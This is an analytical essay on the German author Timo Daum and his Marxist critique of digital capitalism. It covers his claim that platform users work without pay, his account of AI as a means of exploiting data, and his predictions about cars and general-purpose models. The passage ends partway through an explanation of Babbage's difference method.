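# Timo Daum: physicist, IT worker and critic of digital capitalism

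## From physics and IT work to writing about capitalism

Timo Daum (born 1967) is a German author and university lecturer who writes about the political economy of digital technology from a Marxist standpoint. He trained as a physicist and worked in the internet and IT industry for almost twenty years. Since 2017 he has published books on what he calls digital capitalism, by which he means the present phase of capitalism, in which collecting and exploiting data moves to the centre of the economy. In these books he mainly argues that online platforms depend on the unpaid activity of their users, that capital uses artificial intelligence to exploit the resulting data, and that privacy is a form of property, which the left should give up in favour of collective control of data.

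### Physics, IT, teaching

According to Werkleitz's *Timo Daum*, a short biography published by a media art organisation in Halle, Daum studied physics at the universities of Karlsruhe and Hamburg and finished his degree in 1994. He then worked in IT for almost twenty years as a developer, online designer and project manager. Hebbel am Ufer's *Timo Daum*, a note from the Berlin theatre, adds that he did this work in Germany and abroad. Neither biography names his employers or products, or says when he did this work. If he entered the industry soon after university, he would have worked in it from the first commercial websites to the smartphone.

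His teaching is just as thinly documented. Hebbel am Ufer lists his subjects as media, online and digital economy. *Timo Daum*, an undated author page in IPS Journal, a magazine of international politics, lists them as digital transformation and business informatics, a German discipline that combines computer science and business studies. Neither source gives his rank or the names of the universities.

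Daum joined a group on digital mobility and social differentiation at the WZB, the Berlin Social Science Center. IPS Journal dates his fellowship there from 2020, but a press kit for his book *Das Auto im digitalen Kapitalismus* (oekom, 2019) already describes him as a guest researcher supporting the group's project. The kit announces the book for 7 October 2019, so unless the publisher revised the text later, he was working with the group by that autumn. The year 2020 may mark a more formal appointment.

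It is less clear whether Daum still holds the fellowship. In *Das postfossile Zeitalter* ("The post-fossil age"), an article for the WZB's own quarterly, Daum (2024) discussed China's part in electrifying the world's transport and asked how countries of the Global South might gain from it. The article shows that he still had a connection to the WZB in 2024, but it doesn't prove that he held a post there, and there is no firm evidence that he is at the WZB in 2026.

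### Books and journalism

The turn to writing began before the first of these books. Hebbel am Ufer mentions a series, "Understanding Digital Capitalism", in the online magazine DAS FILTER, and a conference on basic income that he organised in 2016 with the initiative Mein Grundeinkommen and the magazine Ex-Berliner, under the title "What would you do with a 1000 €?" The books came quickly after that:

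- 2017: *Das Kapital sind wir* ("We Are the Capital"), Edition Nautilus, a critique of the digital economy that won a prize for political books in 2018.
- 2018: *Das Auto im digitalen Kapitalismus* ("The Car in Digital Capitalism"), Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, with an oekom edition in October 2019, on data and algorithms in transport.
- 2019: *Die Künstliche Intelligenz des Kapitals* ("The Artificial Intelligence of Capital"), Edition Nautilus, on AI as a business.
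- 2021: *Die unsichtbare Hand des Plans* ("The Invisible Hand of the Plan"), Karl Dietz, a volume on economic planning that he edited with Sabine Nuss.
- 2026: *Lob der Überwachung* ("In Praise of Surveillance"), Edition Nautilus, his case for a collective data politics.

The publication month of the 2019 AI book, March, comes from an advance notice in *Glaskugel der künstlichen Intelligenz* ("The crystal ball of artificial intelligence"; Daum, 2018), an online essay for the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation. The evidence for the volume with Nuss is *Planwirtschaft 2.0* (2021), a review in the social science magazine Soziopolis, whose record gives the book's subtitle as "Koordination und Kalkül im digitalen Kapitalismus" ("Coordination and calculation in digital capitalism"). *Agiler Kapitalismus* is also attributed to Daum and would fit the research on agile management that Werkleitz mentions, but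 it is not in the list because its publisher and date are unconfirmed.

The Hamburg publisher Edition Nautilus put out three of the five books. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, which awarded the 2018 prize, welcomed Katharina Picandet as its publisher at the ceremony. *Das Kapital sind wir* appeared in a series called Nautilus Flugschrift. *Flugschrift* means pamphlet, which describes the genre fairly well, as these are political arguments for a general public. This book has 268 pages and the 2026 one has 168. A reviewer in the library magazine BuB (2019) placed the first book in a small boom of critical works on digitalisation. In his view, the boom began with *Postcapitalism* by the British journalist Paul Mason, whom Daum mentions several times. The reviewer liked that these books criticise the digital economy from a progressive side without turning against the technology. Daum still takes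 this approach, and the title of the 2026 book expresses it about as strongly as possible.

His shorter pieces appear mostly in left-wing outlets. The Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, which is close to the party Die Linke, published the AI essay in December 2018 and the first version of the car book. In April 2020 Tech Workers Berlin published an English translation of an essay on agile management. The article on China appeared in a research institute's quarterly. In *Teil des Problems* ("Part of the problem"), Daum (2026) summarised the main theses of *Lob der Überwachung* for the daily junge Welt on 13 March 2026, a few days before the book was due. *Unsere Genossenschaft* (2022), by the paper's cooperative, LPG junge Welt, describes the need for a left-wing daily that analyses the world with tools developed by Marx, Engels and Lenin and does not live on advertising. Readers of such a paper already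 see capitalism as the problem but may well need persuading that data protection is part of it, which is what the article mainly argues.

The Innsbrucker Zeitungsarchiv, a newspaper archive, has an undated notice for an article in which Daum asks whether someone who sits with a laptop on their knees, tending profiles and taking in information around the clock, is working. Much of *Das Kapital sind wir* grows out of that question.

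The only records of Daum's work in 2026 are the junge Welt article and the book it announces. There is no record of whether he taught or gave talks that year.

### Capital, surplus value, means of production

Daum takes his basic terms from Karl Marx, who uses them more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech. *Capital* is money or property that its owner uses to make more money. The same van is capital when a delivery firm runs it for profit, but not when a family drives it on holiday. Marx also uses the word for the social relation that makes this increase possible, between people who own what production requires and people who own little besides their ability to work and so sell that ability for a wage.

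The *means of production* are the buildings, machines and raw materials that production requires besides labour. Daum extends the list to algorithms. In the 2018 essay he quotes the Harvard professor Shoshana Zuboff, who describes machine learning (building software by fitting it to data instead of writing out every rule) as an expensive and exclusive "means of production" of this century. The extension is plausible. A programmer can buy a laptop for less than a month's pay, so if ownership of tools still separates owners from workers in the software business, those tools must be ones an individual cannot easily buy, such as very large collections of data and the computers to process them.

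*Surplus value* is the value that workers add beyond what they are paid. Suppose a firm spends 100 euros a day on equipment and materials that it uses up, and 200 euros on a worker's wage, and sells the day's product for 500. In Marx's accounting the equipment and materials only pass their 100 on to the product. The worker's labour adds the other 400, of which 200 comes back as the wage and 200 stays with the owner. In an eight-hour day the worker has then spent four hours replacing the wage and four hours on what Marx calls surplus labour. The ratio of surplus value to wages, here 200 to 200, or 100 per cent, is his measure of exploitation. An owner can raise it by lengthening the day, by holding down the wage, or by getting more work into each hour. If the same worker gets through a tenth more in the same day at the same wage and the same prices, the added value rises to 440 and the surplus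 to 240. (The firm would use up a little more material too, but that cost passes straight through.)

Economists outside the Marxist tradition mostly reject this accounting. They explain prices by supply and demand, and profit as a return on the money invested, a reward for risk or a result of market power. A Marxist can reply that ownership decides who gets the proceeds whichever theory of price is right. That reply is enough to support claims about power, but the claim that a particular group produces surplus value is about where value comes from, so it needs Marx's theory of value or a replacement for it.

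The German word *Verwertung* adds a difficulty in translation. It means putting something to use, and in Marx it also names the process by which capital grows. Daum's 2018 essay uses the word in both senses, for capital and for the data that users generate, and English writers tend to render it as "exploitation". But exploitation in the sense of the example above, *Ausbeutung*, happens to people who work. Nobody can exploit data in that sense, since data do no labour and draw no wage. Anyone who claims that there is exploitation in the data business therefore has to say which people are exploited and what their work consists of.

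### A critic of his own trade

Daum's years in IT are most relevant to his essay on how software teams work. *Collaborative work culture or digital Taylorism?* (Daum, 2020) examines agile management, a family of methods that goes back to a 2001 manifesto by seventeen software experts. The older "waterfall" model ran a project in separate, consecutive phases, with a strict division of labour and extensive documentation. Agile methods replace it with small, self-organising teams that deliver a working piece of the product every couple of weeks.

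In scrum, one of the best-known versions, each of these short cycles is called a *sprint*. At the start, the team meets and picks tasks from a list already ordered by priority. It estimates the size of each task in *story points*, a unit it defines itself. The number of points it completes per sprint is its *velocity*, so a team that finishes tasks worth thirty points in a two-week sprint has a velocity of thirty. A product owner, who is supposed to speak for the customer, replaces the classic project manager, a job Daum once held.

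He grants that all this appeals to the left, because it promises teamwork and flat hierarchies. But he argues that it continues the programme of Frederick W. Taylor, the American engineer who broke factory work into small steps and timed them with a stopwatch. Both systems split work into small units and measure it. Daum borrows a pun from the researcher Ursula Huws, who describes digital labour as "logged" in three senses: it is cut into standard units like timber, done by people who are always logged in, and recorded for later analysis. Everyone on an agile team can also always see what everyone else is doing. Daum concludes that the supervisor has only seemed to disappear, because the team now practises "scientific management" on itself. Its members also take on emotional work, because they have a duty to be enthusiastic about the project. He then extends the argument to private life,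 where people use fitness tracking and self-help books to manage themselves like small companies.

In the terms of the worked example, he is describing more work per hour at the same wage, with the workers doing the pushing.

Scrum differs from Taylorism in who plans the work, which weakens the comparison. Taylor's system moved planning from workers to management, and the Marxist Harry Braverman, whom Daum cites on measurement as a means of control, saw this separation of planning from doing as the core of Taylorism. Scrum gives much of the planning back to the team. Because the team sets its own estimates, velocity is a poor measure of how fast it works. A team under pressure can assign more points to the same tasks, which raises its velocity without raising its output. In Daum's defence, the team decides how to do the work and roughly how fast, but the company still decides what the product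 is for and keeps the proceeds. His argument then depends on the team wanting to raise its velocity, however. He says this becomes the team's primary goal but gives no source.

In the essay, Daum doesn't fill that gap with examples from his own time as a project manager, such as a team he had watched or a quarter in which velocity became the target. Its fifteen notes cite management literature, sociology, a magazine on Daimler's IT strategy and a newspaper article on working conditions in start-ups. His biographies don't mention his employers, so it is unclear whether he ever worked in a scrum team. His background does show in his choice of subject and in his accurate, concise description of the method. The physics and the years of programming probably also help explain why he gave a chapter of *Das Kapital sind wir* to computation, with sections on the "universal machine" and on algorithms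 that learn.

Journalists sometimes overstate what Daum's career qualifies him to explain. In *Unter Strom*, an interview for the youth magazine fluter, Dietrich introduces him as an "IT-Experte" who will explain how digital capitalism works and what dangers it holds. The label is fair when the subject is how software gets made. But whether people produce value for a social network's owner by scrolling through it is a question in economic theory, and twenty years of building websites don't give him special authority on it.

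## The claim that platform users work without pay

In his first book, *Das Kapital sind wir* ("We Are the Capital", 2017), Daum argues that people who search, post and scroll are working without pay for the companies whose services they use. In the introduction, which Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) published as a sample, he imagines describing the present to Marx. When Marx hears of a network where anyone can find the world's knowledge for free, he thinks it sounds like the society he had hoped for. Daum then has to tell him that Google and Facebook profit from that knowledge.

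### Free services and large profits

The book's economic puzzle is about copying. In an invented example, a band spends 10,000 euros recording an album. Each further CD costs 2 euros to press and ship, while each further copy of the digital file costs a fraction of a cent, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Sellers who compete on price will push the price of the file down towards that fraction of a cent, and the band won't recover its 10,000 euros. Economists call the cost of one more copy the marginal cost. In a passage that BuB quotes, Daum says that this cost tends towards zero for digital goods, while markets depend on ownership and scarcity, which are hard to enforce for information.

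Paul Mason concluded that an economy built on such goods cannot remain capitalist. Daum disagrees in *Capitalism as a service*, an English essay written around the same time as the book, and the companies' balance sheets support his view. He regards digital capitalism as a new phase of capitalism, like Fordism, the age of mass production that began with Henry Ford's car factories.

The companies earn their money from advertising. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a platform gives the album away to a million users and advertisers pay 20 euros a year for each user, or 20 million in all. The platform spends 3 million on staff and 2 million on servers and electricity, and keeps 15 million. The music only attracts users, and the advertisers pay to reach them because the platform knows a good deal about them. The figure of 20 euros is plausible. In a speech printed in the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's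 *Dokumentation der Preisverleihung Das politische Buch 2018* (2018), Katarina Barley, then Germany's justice minister, put Facebook's yearly revenue at 40 billion euros, which comes to about 20 euros for each of its roughly two billion users at the time.

Daum explains the 15 million by comparing the platform to a factory. In his speech at the same event, he called platforms the factories of the 21st century, algorithms their assembly lines and data the raw material. He told Dietrich that algorithms turn this raw material into information that a company, whether Google or a dating agency, can sell, and that this is the core process of digital capitalism.

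### The argument in steps

Daum doesn't number his premises, but the argument needs four:

1. Platforms earn their money from data.
2. Users produce the data, and nobody pays them for it.
3. This activity is labour, and it creates surplus value for the platform's owner.
4. Users have no say in how the system works.

The premise about earnings is true of Google and Facebook, which depend on advertising, but much less true of some other companies Daum names. Apple mainly sells devices, Uber takes a commission on rides, and Microsoft charges for software. All three benefit from data, but they would still have something to sell without it.

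Daum's account of who produces the data follows Christian Fuchs, a media theorist who treats the use of social media as labour. Daum writes that users work for Google in two ways. They have created the web pages without which there would be nothing to search, and each search they make leaves a record that Google keeps. Writing a web page takes effort and produces something other people want, whereas the record is a by-product of searching. Rösch (2023) discusses Fuchs's model in *Die Datenfabrik*, using YouTube as the example and treating users' videos as the raw material. This is a stronger case for calling use work, but YouTube shares advertising income with some of its creators, so their work isn't unpaid.

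The premise that users have no say is the easiest to defend, because accepting it doesn't require any theory of where profit comes from. Barley read out a passage from the book in which Daum says that users "feed a system that would not exist without them", yet have no right to shape it and don't know how it is structured. She agreed with every word.

### Is scrolling labour?

The dispute is about surplus value, and the factory comparison makes it harder to settle. If algorithms are the machines and data the raw material, the 15 million must come from someone's labour, because for Marx only labour adds new value.

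The platform's employees could be producing the surplus. They receive 3 million in wages, so if they alone produced it, their rate of exploitation would be 500 per cent. In *An Unsettling Question for Digital Capitalism*, an essay on his blog ctrl-verlust, the German media theorist Michael Seemann draws the odd conclusion that, by Marx's logic, highly paid developers in the real industry may be among the most exploited people in the world. He compares Netflix, which took in 15.7 billion dollars in 2018 with 5,400 employees, with the video rental chain Blockbuster, which took in 3.24 billion in 2010 with 25,000. That is about 2.9 million dollars per employee against 130,000. The comparison overstates what Netflix's staff produce, though, because much of that revenue pays for films that other people made.

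Daum suggests that the users produce the surplus. Divided among a million users, it comes to 15 euros each per year, so someone who spends 300 hours a year on the platform would be producing 5 cents an hour for its owner. The small sum doesn't refute him, since many people can each lose a little. A bigger difficulty is that users receive no wage, which leaves Marx's ratio of surplus value to wages undefined. Users also differ from Marx's worker, who has no other way to live and has to do what his employer tells him. A Facebook user has no employment contract, doesn't live on the proceeds and can stop at any time.

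Daum would say that stopping isn't so easy. In the book's introduction he writes that people are eager to take part but also have to. He told Dietrich that the designers of social networks want people to feel they must be active all the time, and that what anyone says there is irrelevant as long as the data keep coming. This pressure doesn't by itself make users workers, though it does resemble an employer stretching the working day. Casinos also go to great lengths to keep gamblers at the tables, and gamblers are not considered a workforce.

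Barley described the same facts as a purchase, saying that people think search engines cost nothing but actually pay with their data. If she is right, users aren't unpaid workers, though they may be customers who overpay. Daum told Dietrich that users are both customers and unpaid workers. That is possible, but then the service they receive should count as some kind of pay.

In *Capitalism as a service*, Daum says that Google needs no workers to answer a billion queries a day, because a programme written once does it endlessly, and that the contribution of living labour has become negligible. In the same essay he quotes Fuchs's view that users create value by working for free. These claims can't both be true in Marx's sense, because if searching is labour, Google's users supply a vast amount of it.

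The book contains another explanation, which avoids this contradiction. In Marx, a firm that finds a cheaper method earns an extra profit until its rivals copy the method. Judging by the passages BuB quotes, Daum thinks innovation has become permanent, so this once occasional profit is now continuous. Seemann reads him this way too. On this reading, value comes from innovation, and users contribute because companies use data on what they do to improve old products and develop new ones. I find this much more plausible as a description of a search engine, whose operator can use people's clicks to improve the results.

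It also makes users more like test subjects than workers. Extra profit is always profit beyond what competitors make, so it can explain why Google stays ahead but not where profit in the whole economy comes from.

### Rent instead of wages

The sociologist Philipp Staab looks for the source of the profit outside the platform. In *Digitaler Kapitalismus* (2022), a look back at his 2019 book of that name, he describes the leading internet companies as owners of "proprietary markets". Each owns its marketplace and in effect taxes the sales made there. If a shoemaker sells a pair of shoes for 100 euros and the platform keeps 15 (invented figures again), the platform has made no part of the shoes, and its 15 euros are a rent, which is income from controlling access to something others need.

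In *Politische Ökonomie ohne Soziologie?*, a critique of the book, Kraemer and Gasser (2022) sum up the thesis that the new model no longer mainly exploits labour but skims off profits that other firms have made in production. Workers still lose, because suppliers cannot pay out in wages what the platform has taken from their revenue, as the summary of *Work in digital capitalism* (2026) points out. That text is a chapter from the English edition, Staab's *Markets and power in digital capitalism* (2024). On this account, the shoemaker's employees help pay for the platform's profit even if they never use the app.

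The same reasoning applies to advertising. The shoemaker pays for its adverts out of its earnings from shoes, so the platform's 15 million is a share of value that workers elsewhere have already produced. Marx treated the pure costs of selling as a deduction from surplus value, so a strict Marxist has good reason to side with Staab on this point. Staab reports, however, that Marxist reviewers found his book not Marxist enough.

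Rent also explains more directly than user labour how companies make money from goods that can be copied for free. Seemann writes on ctrl-verlust that the file-sharing service Napster ruined the record companies' business and that Apple rescued it with iTunes. Apple could both offer music and withhold it, and when copying is free, the money goes to whoever controls access. Seemann doubts that an economy that depends on artificial scarcity is still capitalism, whereas Daum thinks capitalism has only become more intense.

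Daum has a good reply to Staab, most of which comes from Kraemer and Gasser. They argue that platforms can collect their rent only because creative workers and online communities fill them with the stories, opinions and tastes that make goods desirable. This shows that the owners depend on the users, but not that the users produce surplus value. The residents of a lively street raise the rents there, and the landlords profit, but the residents aren't working for them. Kraemer and Gasser also use a broader theory of value than Marx's, in which buyers and fans help to create value through what they see in a product.

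Daum could give up the claim about surplus value. He already concedes in *Capitalism as a service* that if capitalism means factory owners exploiting workers who make goods for sale, the digital kind may no longer qualify. He would then be claiming that platforms privately appropriate what their users make together, which is a weaker charge than exploitation but much easier to prove. He could still demand public control, because that demand depends only on users contributing and having no say.

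### Doubly free entrepreneurs

Daum's argument is stronger for people who do get paid. Marx called the wage labourer doubly free, because he was free from serfdom and could sell his labour to anyone, but was also "free" of any property that might have spared him from selling it. In the prize speech Daum describes a new class of doubly free entrepreneurs, among them Uber drivers, self-employed creative workers and click workers, who do small paid tasks online. They are free to make their own business decisions, though the platform's terms and conditions determine everything else, and they are free of means of production because their only capital is themselves.

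One could object that many Uber drivers own a means of production, their car. Daum can answer that the car earns little without the algorithm that finds passengers, which the driver doesn't own. This answer is weaker for a graphic designer with six clients and her own software, who can keep working if she loses one platform. Daum puts her in the same class as the driver, and in the speech he moves directly from both to unpaid users. But the driver sells a service for money and may be paid too little for it, and that complaint is valid whether or not scrolling counts as work.

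He expects this kind of work to spread. He told Dietrich that the permanent job will melt like a glacier, and that a fragmented "micro working class" will have to start from zero on rights and social insurance. In the speech, he gives the example of a Chinese plan to turn almost two million coal and steel workers into self-employed drivers on the ride platform DiDi.

In his 2020 essay on agile management, Daum finds the same figure inside large companies. He argues that the project is replacing the factory. Film crews have long come together for one production and then dispersed, and companies such as SAP and Bosch now organise teams like small firms, with a coach in place of the supervisor. He draws on the French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Ève Chiapello, who described a "new spirit of capitalism" in which being active means starting and joining projects. Employees learn to see themselves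 through the eyes of potential customers. Someone with a monthly salary and protection against dismissal is still in a very different position from a driver who has neither, though employees may well feel this way.

### Basic income and the work of machines

If permanent jobs disappear, so do the contributions that finance the German welfare state. A natural response is a basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Daum had organised a conference on basic income before the book came out, and the book has a chapter on it that BuB's reviewer thought rather out of place. Barley described Daum as a supporter in principle who worries that capital might use the payment to exploit people even more effectively.

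The worry is that a basic income would subsidise platforms. For example, if a driver needs 1,500 euros a month to live and receives a basic income of 1,000, a platform can pay 500 and still find drivers. But a basic income could also push pay up, because a driver who already has 1,000 euros can afford to turn down a bad offer. The effect depends largely on the size of the payment and on what the state cuts to fund it.

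In *Der digitale Kapitalismus ist da und er hat gerade erst angefangen*, a one-page paper for the Social Democratic Party (SPD), Daum (2018) warns that the version of basic income popular in Silicon Valley would replace existing social systems. People would then have to invest their basic income in themselves like any other capital. He proposes a *Grundauskommen* instead, an unconditional basic livelihood that rests on public services and lets people take a full part in society. This only partly answers the objection that a basic income subsidises wages, since free housing or transport would also let employers pay less. Daum does not specify which services he would include, what they would cost or how they would be funded.

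He is more radical about work itself. In the prize speech, he said that people should stop competing with machines for jobs and that machines should do every task they can. He joked that he was all for full employment, but for those who are best at working. The joke reflects a serious objection to factory work. He quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who said that it degrades people to give them a repetitive task that uses less than a millionth of their brain.

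Barley was not convinced that work will run out. People have predicted this in every industrial revolution, she argued, and it has never happened. She also saw plenty of work that nobody was doing. She would like underground stations to have ordinary people whom passengers could ask for help, instead of more cameras. This is a good counterexample to Daum's rule, because many passengers would still prefer a person even though a camera can watch a platform.

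However, Barley and Daum are partly discussing different things. Barley says there is enough work to do, if someone is willing to pay for it. Daum argues that capital needs fewer and fewer wage workers, and he expects many people to end up in worse-paid work, not idle. Barley's argument from history is also weaker than it sounds. Earlier machines took over some tasks but left others for people to move to, and software that can also learn the new tasks may break that pattern.

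### The 2018 prize

Barley was speaking in Berlin on 16 May 2018, where the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the SPD, gave Daum its 10,000-euro prize for the political book of the year, chosen from 187 submissions. The jury, almost all of them current or former librarians, praised his factual and calm account of the power that internet monopolies gain from data, his "courageous" ideas for putting the technology to better use, and above all his ability to explain a complicated subject to a general public. Barley had taken office just as the scandal over Facebook and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica broke. She expected public attention to data to fade within a year or two, and was glad the award came while it lasted.

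The jury wrote that the worldwide collaboration of "prosumers" provides the material for increasing capital. It did not discuss whether that collaboration is labour in Marx's sense, which is the most disputed step in the book, so the prize is little evidence for or against that step.

The American futurist Alvin Toffler coined the word "prosumer", a blend of "producer" and "consumer", in *The Third Wave* (1980), although Barley, who particularly liked the word, credited Daum with inventing it. Toffler mainly meant people who make things for their own use and keep the benefit, such as home-owners who do their own repairs. Daum's prosumers also produce while they consume, but most of the money goes to the platform's owner.

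## Artificial intelligence as a means of exploiting data

A platform earns very little from records of what people click until it can use them to predict what those people will do next. In his 2018 paper *Glaskugel der künstlichen Intelligenz*, Daum argues that companies use artificial intelligence to make these predictions. He compares raw data to iron ore, which has to be processed before it can be sold, and AI does this processing. His book *Die Künstliche Intelligenz des Kapitals* followed a few months later and may answer some objections to the paper, but the paper's argument is complete without it.

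Daum uses "AI" to mean machine learning, especially deep learning, which trains networks of simple artificial neurons. A network can learn to recognise faces without anyone writing a rule for it. It starts with a large set of adjustable numbers and outputs a name for the face in a photo. After each wrong answer, the training program shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the answer, and repeats this over a huge number of photos. Developers therefore spend less effort on rules and more on collecting examples, and companies with many users have the most examples.

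### The data cycle

Daum describes a loop in which people leave data behind when they use a service. The company trains its software on the data, which improves the service and helps the company predict what its users will do. The better service attracts new users and keeps existing ones, who all leave more data.

Voice assistants fit this description best. Someone who asks a smart speaker for a song also gives the manufacturer a recording of the command, and if she has to repeat herself, the manufacturer learns where the software failed. Daum cites the researchers Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler, who mapped the system behind Amazon's Echo speaker and described its owner as consumer, worker, resource and product at once.

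Daum relies on Shoshana Zuboff for his account of prediction. She says that companies use part of the data to improve their products and treat the rest as a "behavioural surplus", from which they make predictions for sale. Daum sees an obvious analogy with Marx's surplus labour. But an hour of work either covers the worker's wage or goes to the owner, whereas a company can use the same click both to improve its search results and to aim an advert. Nobody can say how many of a user's clicks are surplus, so Zuboff's term doesn't give the theory of unpaid user labour the measure of exploitation it lacks.

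Daum's main example is Netflix. According to his 2018 figures, the company sorts its films and series into 2,000 categories and records the viewing habits of 250 million accounts. (Netflix had about 139 million paying subscribers at the end of that year, so he probably means viewer profiles, several of which can share an account.) A learning algorithm uses this data to make recommendations, which account for 80 per cent of what people watch. He concludes that in four cases out of five the company can predict what we will watch before we know ourselves.

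That doesn't follow. If the start page shows a viewer forty titles and she picks one, this counts as a successful recommendation, although she ignored the other thirty-nine. If recommendations fill most of the screen, most viewing will start from one even if the algorithm is mediocre. To test how well the algorithm predicts her choices, Netflix would have to pick one title in advance, keep it secret and see how often she chose it. The 80 per cent does show how much viewing starts from a selection the company controls, which would support Daum's argument nearly as well.

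The loop also brings smaller gains as the data grow. Suppose a streaming service wants to estimate what share of thriller fans will like a new film, and the true share is about half. With a random sample of 10,000 fans, the estimate will typically be off by about half a percentage point, and with a million, by about a twentieth of a point. A hundred times as much data makes the estimate ten times as precise, but viewers won't notice the difference. More data still help with rare tastes and with harder tasks such as understanding speech, so a large platform keeps an advantage, but a smaller one than its share of the data suggests.

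According to Daum's formula for the business, a lot of data plus AI algorithms equals profitable business models. He illustrates it with DeepMind, the British company that Google bought in 2014, whose program AlphaGo beat the world's best player at the board game Go. But AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned the game by playing against itself, without human examples or data from users. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also needed a great deal of computing power, which the formula leaves out.

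### The assembly line

Daum wants the left to take an interest in AI because he sees it as a means of control as well as a source of profit. He compares it with the assembly line, which made factory work more efficient and gave managers power over workers. He writes that companies use AI to get more out of users' unpaid activity and to monitor the digital workforce.

After Ford introduced the moving assembly line for the Model T in 1913, the time it took to assemble a chassis fell from more than twelve hours to about an hour and a half. The line also set the pace of work, so foremen no longer had to tell slow workers to hurry. Marx had noticed that earlier machines were also used both to speed up production and to control workers. In *Vectors for Workers*, the Venice philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli (2025) quotes Marx's remark that machinery is "the most powerful weapon for suppressing strikes".

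The comparison works well for people whose income depends on a platform, but badly for users, who lose no wages when they leave. *Mythos der Maschine?* (Heiland, Schütt and colleagues, 2024) reports that software that helps to hire, fire and supervise staff has spread from delivery work into many other jobs.

Heiland and colleagues also describe workers whom Daum's cycle leaves out. Machine learning usually needs examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Companies pass this work to click workers, often in the Global South, who spend hours describing street photos or sorting out images that may be pornographic, for low pay and under pressure. Marx's accounting applies much more readily to them than to Netflix viewers, because click workers sell their labour.

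### Cars as a test case

Daum applied his theory to the car industry in *Das Auto im digitalen Kapitalismus*. oekom's announcement of the book, *Verkehr à la Silicon Valley?* (2019), quotes him as saying that the days of the classic car are numbered and that the traditional car industry's skills are less and less in demand. He expects Tesla, Uber and Google to take over transport but denies that this will make it sustainable.

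Judging by the table of contents of the oekom edition, the book covers electric, automatic and shared cars, then fleets of robotaxis. Daum calls Tesla a digital company that also builds cars, and titles his section on sharing "Yes, but publicly, please!" He also discusses what cities could do with transport data and defends driving bans.

In the 2018 paper, he treated the launch of a taxi service by Google's sister company Waymo that December as the start of commercial, fully autonomous driving. He attributed Waymo's lead largely to its head start in training data. The launch was more modest than he suggested, since most of the first passengers in Phoenix still had a safety driver at the wheel. Waymo did not open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020.

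However, he was right to pick Waymo, which now runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. In its own safety analyses, the company found that its cars had fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, but it has also had to issue safety recalls.

I doubt that data explain this lead. Tesla's customers have driven far more miles with the company's cameras running than Waymo's fleet has, yet Waymo carried passengers without a driver years earlier. Uber knew where millions of people wanted to go, but that didn't help it build a self-driving car, and it sold the division in 2020. Waymo collected much of its early data with its own cars and paid test drivers, so the first step in Daum's cycle, in which users produce the data without pay, hardly occurred. Its parent company could also pay for a decade of testing. Waymo still gets its vehicles from established carmakers such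 as Jaguar, so their skills are still in demand, even if they end up as suppliers to whoever runs the app.

### What general-purpose models change

Daum described the AI systems of 2018 as "learned idiots", a phrase he borrowed from the researcher Pat Langley, because they were very good in one field and useless outside it. This was accurate at the time, since AlphaGo, for example, could not recommend films. The description is now out of date, because a single model can write software, interpret photographs, draft contracts and prove theorems.

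He also wrote that companies use AI primarily to find out what we will buy next. That claim was too narrow even in 2018. The same paper discusses robots and self-driving cars. Netflix, which carried no advertising at the time, used its predictions to stop subscribers from cancelling. The claim is less true today, because companies such as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, earn their money by selling access to their models.

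Companies of this kind usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. At a hypothetical price of 10 euros per million tokens, a contract summary of 2,000 tokens costs 2 cents. The seller doesn't need to know what the customer will buy next. Pasquinelli takes a bleaker view, in which workers have to buy tokens and so pay to automate part of their own work. Often, however, the employer pays for the tokens as a business expense, like any other software. Daum's description still fits Google's search business and Facebook.

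Daum expected the big digital corporations of Silicon Valley and China to become the gatekeepers of AI. Google is among the leaders, but OpenAI and Anthropic make models at least as good, and neither started with a search engine or a social network full of user data. This is stronger evidence against a decisive data advantage than anything in the car industry. Both companies did take large investments from the established corporations and rent computers from them, so Daum's prediction that these corporations would hold power over AI is better supported than his explanation that their power would come from data.

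In 2018 Daum adopted Nick Srnicek's view that capital turned to data in response to decades of weak productivity. Srnicek has since moved on to a new question, opening *Silicon Empires* (2026) by asking where the value of generative AI lies. Sachenbacher (2026) finds little value in it in *Technologische Heilsversprechen*, an article in junge Welt. He calls generative AI a "false" productive force because building and running it takes a lot of labour and he sees no matching gain in the economy.

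His own evidence is slightly more favourable than that. The studies he cites forecast productivity gains of a few per cent at best over a longer period, but a few per cent of a whole economy is a large sum. He also accepts that the boom may still lead to productive technologies.

There is no record of anything by Daum on generative AI or on AI risk since 2023, so it is unknown whether he would still defend what he wrote in 2018.

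### General intellect

General-purpose models do strengthen one part of Daum's account, his use of Marx's idea of the *general intellect*. This is the accumulated knowledge of society, which Marx thought capital absorbs into its machines. Daum's chapter on the idea in *Das Kapital sind wir* is subtitled "the transformation of knowledge into capital". In the 2018 paper he complains that the best scientists, the most advanced neural networks and the largest data collections, which make up much of the general intellect, mostly serve to sell us things.

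Language models are much closer than Netflix to what Marx had in mind, because developers train them on books, scientific papers, encyclopaedias and program code, and then sell access to the result. The description is a stretch for Netflix, since records of what people watch are hardly the knowledge of humanity.

The companies own the trained models and, in some cases, the computers, but they haven't taken the knowledge away from anyone, since anyone can still read the encyclopaedia. Ownership of the models is less exclusive than Daum's theory would suggest, because Chinese developers let anyone download models only some months behind the best. The hardware is harder to get. Sachenbacher puts the combined investment of seven American technology corporations at around 560 billion dollars and says that the profits so far have gone mainly to hardware makers such as Nvidia.

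Pasquinelli also thinks that capital appropriates common knowledge through AI, but he starts from work rather than data. In *Theorien der Automatisierung von der industriellen Fabrik bis zu KI-Plattformen*, Pasquinelli (2024) argues that people first divide a job into simple steps and that engineers then build machines to carry them out. His best example is the calculating engine that Charles Babbage designed in the 1820s. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had divided the calculation of logarithm tables like factory work, and Babbage set out to mechanise de Prony's procedure, the method of differences.

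Square numbers show how the method works. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and these differences always grow by 2. To find the next square, a clerk adds 2 to 7 to get 9, then adds 9 to 16 to get 25. A person or machine that can only add can therefore continue the table indefinitely.

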